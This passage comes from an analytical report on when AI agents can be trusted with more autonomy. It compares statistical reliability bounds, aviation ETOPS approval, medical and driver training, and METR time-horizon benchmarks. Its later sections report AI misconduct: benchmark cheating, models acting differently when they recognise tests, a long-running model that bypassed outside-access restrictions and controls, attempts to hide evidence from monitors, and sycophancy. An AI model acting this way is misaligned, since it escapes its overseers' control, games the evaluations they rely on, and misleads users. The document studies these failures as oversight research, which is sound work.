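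The advantage also disappears after a failure. To support a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles with one death recorded, their method required 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, while a standard Bayesian calculation that initially treated all failure rates as equally likely required 1.2 billion. In the exchange Jones quotes, Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on both this study and the 1993 one, wrote that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it".

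### Assumptions that fail for AI agents

Most of these calculations assume that the system doesn't change, that its tasks are independent and of a constant kind, and that people can see its failures. Strigini concedes in the same exchange that such assumptions are normally wrong. He still finds the calculations useful, because a record that is too short under ideal conditions is certainly too short under real ones. For an AI agent, the gap between ideal and real conditions can be large.

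An agent's tasks are often correlated. If the coding agent misunderstands how a new feature should work, it may make the same mistake in every merge for that feature. Suppose its 1,200 merges belong to 60 features, with 20 merges each. If every merge for a feature succeeds or fails together, the agent has had only 60 independent chances to fail, and the bound is 3/60, or 5%, instead of 0.25%. The right bound probably lies between the two. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in AI agents that work in digital workspaces, accounts for such correlation when it estimates uncertainty. Its test cases come from 76 source tasks, and it resamples whole tasks, with all their cases, rather than treating each case as separate evidence.

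The mix of tasks also changes, especially when people give an agent harder work as they come to trust it. If 1,140 of the agent's 1,200 merges corrected documentation and 60 changed payment software, its record supports a bound of 5% for payments, because the documentation merges provide little evidence about payment work.

Discarding earlier records completely may be too strict, however. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in winter and must now show that it is safe in summer, when difficult conditions are less common. If they assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving adds less and less. In this example, the new work is probably easier than the old. An agent moving from documentation to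 payments takes on harder work, so its old record should count for even less.

Harm can also go unseen. If people notice only a share d of the harmful merges, a record with no known harm supports a bound of about 3/(dn). When they notice one in ten, 1,200 apparently clean merges support a bound of 2.5%, the same as 120 perfectly checked merges. A busier agent may also reduce the share that people notice. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report on more than 10,000 developers, in which AI adoption was associated with increases of 98% in merged pull requests, 91% in review time and 9% in defects per developer. Adoption may not have caused all of the change, but the figures suggest that an agent can produce work faster than a team can check it.

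The agent's behaviour may change once its work is no longer reviewed. All 1,200 merges took place under review, so the record doesn't show how the agent performs without it. This matters most if the agent can tell whether anyone is checking its work, but it can matter even if the agent isn't deceptive, because reviewers' comments may have been keeping it on track during long tasks. The company could test this by merging a random tenth of changes without prior review, without telling the agent which ones, and examining them thoroughly afterwards. At 40 merges a day, this would produce only 120 unreviewed merges in 30 days, so the bound for unreviewed work would again be 2.5%. It would also expose customers to those merges before anyone had checked them, so it suits only changes that the company can reverse.

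### When a new version arrives

Updates limit how long a record any one version can build. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, leaving gaps of 84 and 69 days. A 60-day waiting period that began on each release day would have ended 24 days before the first replacement and 9 days before the second. A 90-day period would still have been running when each replacement was released. The comparison is approximate, because a legal wait could begin when training ends rather than at release, and might not cover an update that was only slightly more capable.

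If the coding agent used each model until its replacement arrived, at 40 merges a day it would make 3,360 merges with Fable 5 and 2,760 with Fable 5.1. Clean records of those lengths support rates of about 0.09% and 0.11%. To reach the 30,000 merges needed to support a rate of 1 in 10,000 before each model was replaced, the agent would have to make about 357 a day with Fable 5 and 435 with Fable 5.1. A company that always adopts the newest model at once may therefore never have enough evidence for that rate.

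Repairs shorten the usable record in the same way, and developers are most likely to change a system after the failures they learn most from. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that if a car caused a death during testing, the redesign that followed could make the existing data obsolete.

How much of the old record still counts depends on how sure the company is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues (2020) imagine a car that has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to meet the requirement with 90% prior confidence, before its maker replaces the software. The table converts their results into merges for a coding agent that has already made 7,500 clean merges.

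| Confidence that the new version is no worse | More clean miles for the car | More clean merges for the agent | Days at 40 merges a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 2,100 | About 52 |
| 80% | About 170 million | More than 18,000 | More than 450 |

A 1% doubt about the update sets the agent back 52 days, most of the time between two Fable releases. With 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as much evidence as the old one did. This is because the old version started with strong evidence that it had reached the engineering goal, while the new one has only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version increases the evidence the new one needs. Such a record makes it likely that the old version was almost perfect, which leaves more room for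 the new one to be worse.

The supplier's history alone may not justify high confidence in an update. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper includes a formula for judging a development method by its past successes. If an observer knows only that all n attempts so far have succeeded, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe updates, that is 6/7, or about 86%. Reaching 99% would take 98 safe updates in a row. The company can gain more confidence by testing the new version on the same tasks as the old one, but how much more depends on how closely those tests resemble the agent's real work.

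### Familiarity and reliability

People often come to trust an agent more as they use it, even if it hasn't become more reliable. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the share of sessions with full automatic approval roughly doubled as users gained experience, which Anthropic described as "a steady accumulation of trust".

According to the study, some of the rise may also come from users learning to set up Claude Code the way they preferred, since it asks for approval of every action by default. Anthropic's chart of automatic approval covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Newer models appeared while they were gaining experience, so someone with 750 sessions may have been using a better model than they started with. People who disliked the agent were probably also less likely to reach 750 sessions, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among those who did. The data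 don't establish how much of the rise was due to the agent's good performance.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Part of the increase may reflect a different way of supervising rather than closer supervision, because a user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Neither the approvals nor the interruptions show how often the agent caused harm, or how often users stepped in soon enough to prevent it.

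A company could separate familiarity from reliability by comparing new and experienced users of the same version, on the same days and on similar tasks. If the experienced users approved automatically twice as often, an improvement in the agent could not explain the difference. The company would still need to count harmful actions to know which group judged the agent more accurately.

The coding agent's reviewer faces the same difficulty. By day 30 she has approved 1,200 merges and knows the agent's style well. If the agent's true rate of harmful merges were 1 in 1,200, she would still have a 37% chance of seeing a clean month, which would look the same to her as a month with a flawless agent. Her confidence could reasonably grow with either agent, but in a second month at the same pace, the flawed agent would produce an average of one harmful merge and the flawless agent none.

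Readiness includes the people who oversee the system, so a supervisor's experience has value. She may have learned which files the agent handles badly and when it tends to claim success too early. She keeps that knowledge when the supplier replaces the model, although the company can't simply carry over the agent's record. Some of what she learned will still apply to the new version, but some may lead her to look for the old model's mistakes when the new one makes different ones.

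## What other fields have found

Long before AI agents existed, regulators and employers had to decide when to give machines and people more independence. Some replaced a required period of service with other evidence, and others kept the period and measured its effects. The best-documented replacement comes from aviation.

### The Boeing 777 and the missing period of service

For decades, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of a suitable airport, so that a plane that lost one engine could land before it lost the other. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, traces the restriction to piston engines, which in 1952 failed on average once every 4,000 flight hours. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration began to allow exceptions, known as ETOPS (extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes).

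By the end of 1988, the FAA was using stages to decide how far a plane could fly from an airport. A plane and engine combination normally qualified to fly up to 120 minutes away after the world fleet had run it for 250,000 engine-hours. To qualify for 180 minutes, it normally needed another year of reliable flying at 120, with no more than 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

This rule combined exposure, time and a required result. The exposure was large enough to be informative, because an engine that just met the standard would average five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. Twenty twin-engine planes flying 12 hours a day would need about 17 months to accumulate that many hours.

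Boeing wanted its new 777 to have 180-minute approval on the day it entered service. Airlines could buy three- and four-engine rivals that were free to cross oceans at once, and few wanted to wait years to use a long-range plane fully. FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out what Boeing had to provide in place of the service record:

1. *Design.* Boeing had to design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules had required only that the plane stay safe after one.
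2. *Past failures.* It had to list the relevant problems of its earlier planes and show how the new design avoided them.
3. *Tests.* One engine of each type had to run for 3,000 cycles, each equivalent to one flight. A complete plane with each engine type then had to make 1,000 flights in imitation of an airline's schedule, at least 500 of them with an engine that was already well used.
4. *Results.* The failures during flight testing had to be similar in kind and frequency to those of planes that already had 180-minute approval.
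5. *Tracking.* Boeing had to fix any problem that could affect the safety of these flights before approval, and keep reporting new ones for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in service.

The last item used the same number of hours as the old service requirement, but the FAA had changed those hours from a condition for approval to a period of close monitoring after it. The FAA also required an engine on a test stand to accumulate cycles faster than any engine in the fleet, so that faults caused by wear would appear there before they appeared in flight over an ocean.

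The FAA chose 3,000 cycles because 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier approved planes had appeared by that point. One commenter objected that no test programme could demonstrate such low failure rates statistically, and the FAA agreed. According to DeSantis, the 777's test programme had flown about 3,000 hours by 1995, or 6,000 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.5 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, 25 times the permitted rate.

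The regulator therefore set no shutdown rate for the tests and relied on two patterns from earlier planes. Planes with more design problems during testing generally had more problems in service, and most early unreliability came from flaws in design or manufacture, which thorough testing could find, rather than from random failures.

The Airbus A320 gave the FAA some reason to think that a plane could be mature from the start. It had only two engine shutdowns in its first two years. Four months after it entered service, its shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine hours, seven times the limit for 180-minute flights, because the fleet had flown so few hours. The rate fell to the limit after 16 months, as the hours grew and the first shutdown dropped out of the rolling average. Someone looking only at the trend could have concluded that the engines had improved with time in service.

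One commenter objected to the substitution and wanted to start at 120 minutes, then allow 180 after 20,000 engine-hours for engines derived from existing ones and 50,000 for new designs. Europe's regulators adopted much the same rule. United Airlines, the first to fly the 777, voluntarily kept to 120 minutes for the first few months to satisfy its pilots.

### How the 777 performed

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a proposal to revise the tests, reviewed the results. Each of the three engine types went at least its first year of service without a shutdown, but shutdown rates then rose.

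| Engine | 180-minute approval | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | When it peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | May 1995 | 0.018 | October 1996 |
| General Electric GE90 | October 1996 | 0.021 | July 1998 |
| Rolls-Royce Trent | October 1996 | 0.016 | December 1997 |

The FAA described the shutdown rates of all three engine types as within the limit of 0.02, although the GE90's rate exceeded it slightly for one month. The FAA also admitted that engineers had found significant design problems in every engine type after approval, and that for two years it had worried that the process had failed. If each of those problems had caused a shutdown, the rates would have been much higher.

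It is not clear that a one-year wait would have worked better. If the FAA had looked only at shutdowns, each engine would have finished the year without one. Less serious events gave earlier warning. In October 1995, four months after the 777 entered service, one of the planes diverted because its oil gauge had dropped to zero. A year of service could have been useful if people had investigated such events, but the 777's tracking system required those investigations even without a wait.

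Design testing also couldn't catch every human error. Both Pratt & Whitney shutdowns that the FAA listed came from plastic shipping caps left in oil lines during a fleet upgrade.

The FAA's most useful finding was that a more thorough inspection and analysis of the engines after the 3,000-cycle tests could have revealed most of the early failure modes. When Boeing and the engine makers took the engines apart, they recorded some worn or damaged parts as minor deviations from normal, and similar parts later caused shutdowns and diversions. The engines had run for long enough to show the problems, but nobody had asked what the wear and damage would lead to.

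The amended rule, published in the Federal Register (2003), required a complete teardown and an analysis of anything abnormal. It also replaced the 1,000 flights with a demonstration of long flights and diversions. Only 91 of the original 1,000 had lasted two hours or more, although the approval was for long ocean crossings. Fewer flights that resembled those crossings would have been more informative.

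Over the longer term, ETOPS flights have had a good safety record. Boeing (2007) estimated that the 777 made its millionth ETOPS flight in May 2007. In March 2003, a United 777 lost the use of an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. DeSantis argues that no ETOPS flight has been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address, but his claim depends on excluding several crashes that he attributes to other causes.

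The Boeing 777 was ready for long flights over water before its day-to-day reliability matched that of an older plane. Boeing had aimed for 98% of departures to be free of technical delay from the start, a level airlines normally expect after three years. Norris and Kingsley-Jones report in the aviation press that United admitted its expectations may have been unrealistic.

Regulators have since kept both routes. The FAA's *Appendix K* still allows approval based on 250,000 engine-hours of service, and the FAA can reduce that number if an applicant has compensating evidence. Airlines also need their own approval. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) compares an accelerated method, which allows up to 180 minutes from the first day, with one that starts at 75 or 90 minutes and requires about 12 months of operating experience.

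The 777 resembles an AI system in some ways. The required failure rate was too low to demonstrate by testing, the maker wanted early approval for commercial reasons, and new versions kept being introduced. For more powerful versions of the engines, the FAA accepted the original long tests and required smaller tests of whatever had changed.

The main difference is that engineers understood well how engines fail. They had decades of earlier failures to study, and knew roughly how many cycles it took for most to appear. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI agents. An AI agent may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which an engine can't do. Even in aviation, past failures can be a poor guide to new technology. Boeing designed its 787 for ETOPS from the beginning, but regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two serious failures of its lithium-ion batteries.

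### Doctors' years in practice

Patients and hospitals often treat a doctor's years in practice as a sign of quality. To test that belief, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic review*, collected 62 studies from 59 papers published between 1966 and June 2004. Each study measured doctors' knowledge or the quality of their care, and recorded their age or the time since they qualified.

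| How performance changed with more years in practice | Studies |
|---|---|
| Worse on every measure | 32 |
| Worse on some measures, no change on others | 13 |
| No association | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| Better on some or all measures | 2 |

Nearly three quarters of the studies found some decline in the quality of care as doctors gained experience, and only two found a lasting improvement. In 15 of them, doctors with more years in practice were less likely to follow standards for diagnostic and screening tests. Choudhry called the results paradoxical in the Harvard Gazette (2005), since most people assume that clinical experience improves care.

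The review doesn't show that practice makes doctors worse. Most studies of this kind compare older and younger doctors at one moment, and the older ones trained when medicine was different. A doctor who still works as she did 20 years ago will score lower against a new guideline without having lost any skill. The measures also favour testable knowledge and care that examiners can check against a standard. According to American Medical News (2005), the review acknowledges that judgement and humanism might improve with age.

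Fletcher, who had practised internal medicine, told the same newspaper that an older doctor can feel comfortable and have patients who like her confidence without keeping up with the evidence. Doctors often get weak feedback. If a patient does badly on an outdated treatment, the doctor may never learn that a newer one would have worked better. Years of practice can therefore make her more confident without correcting her mistakes, much as a reviewer can grow used to a coding agent whose faults she never sees.

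These studies cover doctors who had finished training, so they don't show whether trainees should advance after a fixed number of years or once they have demonstrated competence. *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour and colleagues, 2002), a randomised trial of 16 surgical residents, comes closer to answering this. One group practised on a simulator until they performed as well as experienced surgeons, however long that took, while the other had only the standard training. Each resident then removed part of a gallbladder from its bed in a real operation, and assessors who didn't know which group the resident was in counted errors on video.

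Residents who trained on a simulator until they reached the standard made an average of 1.19 errors, compared with 7.38 for residents who had no simulator training, and worked 29% faster. This is good evidence that training to the standard prepared them for that part of the operation. But it doesn't separate the effect of requiring the standard from the effect of using the simulator. A fairer test would train both groups on the simulator, stopping one after a fixed number of hours and the other when they reached the standard.

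An AI agent's knowledge can become outdated even though its weights don't deteriorate. A coding agent trained before a software library changed may keep writing code for the old version, and another year of service would only make it more out of date.

### Learner drivers

Graduated driver licensing, which combines a performance test with waiting periods, is the best argument that a waiting period helps by itself. New Zealand introduced the first full system in 1987, and most of the United States followed from the 1990s. A learner first drives only with a supervisor, usually for at least six or 12 months. After passing a test, the new driver may drive alone, but not late at night or with several young passengers, and receives a full licence later.

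Young drivers have fewer crashes under graduated licensing, for at least three possible reasons. They may have matured a little during the wait, they may have practised more, or they may be driving less and in safer conditions. Only the first two changes make a driver safer on a given journey.

*Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) provides evidence for the third. American states with strong graduated licensing programmes had 26% fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers than they would have had without them, but 12% more involving 18-year-olds. Across ages 16 to 19, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Some teenagers may have waited until 18 to avoid the restrictions and then started driving with little practice, in which case the programmes only delayed some of the crashes they seemed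 to prevent at 16.

Maturity and practice are hard to separate because they usually increase together. *Changes in Collision Rates Among Novice Drivers During the First Months of Driving* (Mayhew, Simpson and Pak, 2003) reports that new drivers' crash rate in Nova Scotia fell by about 41% over seven months. Seven months of maturing can hardly explain so large a fall, so practice probably accounts for much of it.

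Sweden separated the two more directly in 1993. It lowered the age at which people could start supervised driving from 17½ to 16 but kept the minimum age for a licence at 18. Gregersen and colleagues (2000), in *Sixteen Years Age Limit for Learner Drivers in Sweden*, found that those who started early practised for an average of about 118 hours, compared with fewer than 50 before the change. Once licensed, they had roughly 40% fewer crashes for the distance they drove. They were no older than earlier drivers when they began driving alone, so maturity can't explain the difference. But families chose whether to start early, and more careful families may have been more likely to do so.

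The extra year and a half mattered because learners used it to practice. Legislators have found it hard to require that practice directly. In a national American study, McCartt and colleagues (2010) found that raising the minimum age for a learner's permit by one year was associated with a 13% lower rate of fatal crashes at ages 15 to 17, but they found no separate effect from the number of practice hours that states required. Parents usually certify those hours themselves, and the authorities rarely check. When the hours go unchecked, a long waiting period may produce more practice than an hours requirement, because families have more opportunities to go driving.

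Some places let learner drivers shorten the wait by taking a course. Ontario, for example, cut the minimum from 12 months to eight for those who took one. Evaluations in Ontario and British Columbia found higher crash rates among learners who shortened their wait this way. People in a hurry to drive may be riskier drivers anyway, so the course need not have made anyone worse. Still, the authorities were accepting proof of attendance in place of months of possible practice, and attendance is much weaker evidence than the 777's tests.

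A human learner improves during the wait, but a coding agent with fixed weights generally doesn't unless someone adds the reviewer's corrections to its instructions. The restrictions on night driving and passengers are easier to adapt to agents, since a company can limit a new agent to work where mistakes do little harm.

### Driverless cars and trucks

California licenses automated vehicles in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Another agency decides whether companies may carry paying passengers. In 2025 the department proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

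Fifty thousand miles is very little evidence of safety. If a car completed them without a crash, the rule of three would support a rate below 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, about 32 times the human rate for reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock used. The minimum can reveal that a car is plainly not ready, and it ensures that a company has some experience before it applies, but the case for a permit also needs other evidence.

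In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, describes how it decides whether a new software release is ready. It uses several kinds of evidence to assess the risk that would remain if it deployed that release, then follows a formal process to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Because Waymo assesses each release separately, it does not assume that an old version's driving record applies to a new one. However, Waymo both produces the evidence and makes the decision.

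Companies have also announced dates, often years ahead. Cruise was General Motors' driverless taxi company, and Aurora develops driverless trucks.

| Company | What it planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A driverless taxi service in Phoenix by the end of 2018 | It opened in December 2018 with safety drivers, and to the general public without them in October 2020 |
| Cruise | A taxi service in San Francisco by the end of 2019 | It began charging for driverless rides in June 2022; California suspended its permits in October 2023, after a car dragged a pedestrian |
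| Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | It missed the date |
| Tesla | Paid rides in Austin in June 2025 | It opened that month, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| Aurora | Driverless trucks in Texas by the end of 2024 | It began in spring 2025, then put an observer back in the driver's seat in May at the truck maker's request |

Waymo in 2018 and Tesla in 2025 met their launch dates by offering less autonomy than people had expected. That is safer than removing the human on schedule, but it makes the date almost useless as a measure of progress. A late launch isn't necessarily safe. Cruise missed its target date by more than two years and still lost its permits after a serious accident.

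Automated driving is the closest of the four fields to AI agents. Its systems rely on machine learning, developers update them often, and the failures that matter most are too rare to count before launch. But a coding agent that works on many kinds of software may be harder to judge than a car, which has one main job and whose crashes are usually obvious.

### When time was a reasonable proxy

Time was most useful as a proxy when the learner stayed the same, practice accumulated at a known rate and failures were visible. Twin-engine airliners met all three conditions. Each record covered one combination of plane and engine, airlines knew how many hours they flew, and a crew was almost certain to notice an engine shutdown. The FAA still counted engine-hours as well as months.

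A fixed waiting period comes close to working for learner drivers, because the same person takes the test and later drives alone, and crashes are hard to hide. But a year on a learner's permit may contain 100 hours of practice or almost none. The Swedish change worked because learners practised for more hours as well as more months. Doctors accumulate practice steadily, but medical standards change and many of their mistakes stay hidden, so years in practice became a poor guide to quality.

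An AI agent meets the first condition only until its supplier replaces the model. The second is easy to check because the company can count the agent's tasks rather than estimate them from the calendar. The company has to work hardest to meet the visibility condition.

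## Whether tests reveal what longer use reveals

A company that grants an AI system autonomy based on performance evidence assumes, as the FAA did when it approved the 777, that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. Tests sometimes work, as when OpenAI found unauthorised behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra before release and delayed the model. But in April 2025 and again in 2026, OpenAI's tests missed faults that appeared once people began using its models.

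### What a time horizon measures

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and it has become the best-known measure of how much work an AI agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks that a program can score automatically, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
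2. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task.
3. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the attempts for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

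p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two values imply a β of about 0.6, from which the rest of the table follows.

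| Required success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | About 18 minutes |
| 95% | About 5 minutes |
| 99% | About 20 seconds |

Nobody has measured the last three values. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Even the 80% figure depends partly on the agent's performance on much longer tasks. METR (2026) explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its two ends separately, so an agent that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The table still gives good reason not to leave an agent alone for 12 hours just because it has a 12-hour horizon.

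The average also hides large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company might safely give such an agent one kind of two-hour job but find it useless at another.

The most important gap for unattended work is that METR measures success rather than harm. An agent that stops and reports a problem gets the same score as one that deletes a customer's data. If the coding agent succeeded at 80% of its 40 daily tasks, the company could accept the eight failures only if the agent abandoned those tasks without merging any faulty code. A less capable agent that always stops when it is stuck may therefore be safer to leave unattended than a more capable one that doesn't.

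### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The model sometimes obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

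| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of the three robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the suite had few long tasks to begin with. METR (2026) had noted in a February progress report that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the suite it was using. The problem is mainly with these long measurements. When METR enlarged the suite in January and re-estimated 14 models, the new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

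How a company should score cheating on a test depends on what it is using the test to decide. If it is deciding whether to trust an agent with more work, cheating should count as a failure, and probably also as a serious fault in itself. If it is checking whether an agent has reached a capability threshold, an agent that breaks into the test environment may have demonstrated the skill the threshold covers, although it hasn't shown that it could do the task as set. If the company doesn't set the scoring rule before the test, it can choose afterward between results that differ more than twentyfold.

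METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of other leading models. But it based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Because METR had used confidential information, OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published account, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

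METR has since added longer tasks, and published its new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

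The new suite also includes work that a program can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evidence gate based on tasks with clear answers could pass an agent with poor judgement in the rest of its job.

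### From the test suite to the office

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's agents perform in its own research, which gives some idea of how well test results carry over. The estimated success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

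An agent with a 50% horizon of a working week should complete well over half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks if METR's and OpenAI's measures are comparable, but they are only roughly so. METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to each problem, while someone who already knows the project may need far less time. Researchers also give agents vague or impossible requests, which METR's suite avoids. OpenAI's figures cover all the agents its staff were using, not only the newest.

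In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that the gap between benchmark results and real work is large. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The exact multiples are uncertain because he converted scores from a general capability index instead of using METR's direct measurements. Still, both his figures and OpenAI's suggest that a company should not use a benchmark to decide how long an agent can work unattended.

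Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's figures up to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Those successes are poor evidence of how the agents would do without human help.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness", or knowledge of its own circumstances, in GPT-5.6 Sol and found it reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR did not publish how often this happened, and such reasoning doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result.

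Such a change in behaviour could let an unsafe agent pass a gate. Suppose the coding agent would make a harmful change in 1% of ordinary tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Over 1,500 tests it would make an average of only 1.5 harmful changes, and it would have a 22% chance of making none. If it passed, it would then make about 12 harmful merges a month. More tests would help because the agent would fail to recognise some of them, but no number would be enough if it recognised every one.

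Models can also mistake a live environment for a simulation, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did, and may then do real damage while acting as if their actions had no consequences.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can catch such problems only if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that Astra has a 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes without any written reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is imprecise because the group had few tasks hard enough to test it, but the UK's AI Security Institute arrived at a similar 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

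A monitor would not see work that Astra did without writing anything down, so a clean written record is weaker evidence than it was when models could do very little without one. The result doesn't show that Astra conceals plans, since solving a puzzle this way is different from planning misconduct.

In 2026, evaluators could still learn a good deal from models' written reasoning. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and credited OpenAI with not training the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, which might have taught it to hide its intentions. But the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR would therefore be more worried if a future model showed far fewer of these tendencies, because the model might just have learned to avoid detection. A release gate that counts only observed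 misbehaviour would pass such a model as readily as an honest one. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether a model is hiding misbehaviour, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes faults that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company then allowed limited internal use under monitoring.

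When this model met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. In one case the user told it to report its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. After about an hour it found a way past the restrictions on outside access and posted the results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

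In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a control that had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence. Safeguards that checked one action at a time were poorly suited to catching this.

OpenAI paused access after incidents like these and made four changes before restoring it:

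1. *Evaluations.* It turned the observed failures into new tests, and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use.
2. *Training.* It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to retain them.
3. *Monitoring.* A new monitor reviewed the whole course of a run rather than single actions. It could pause the work and alert the user, who decided whether to continue.
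4. *User control.* Users could more easily inspect long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay is encouraging, but it covered situations OpenAI already knew about, so it gives less assurance about new kinds of failure, which were the original problem.

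By 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. On the same day, according to Help Net Security, it shut down a service used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. These reports don't contradict each other, since the first covers a monitored group of users and the second covers training systems, but they show that a good record in one part of a company may reveal little about another.

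OpenAI gave no figures for the number of users, the hours of use or the rate of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate how much exposure it took to find the faults. The length of each run clearly mattered, though. If a model needed an hour to get past a restriction, a 20-minute test would not have caught it, however many times OpenAI repeated the test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

More than a year earlier, OpenAI had released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after its tests came back mostly positive. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

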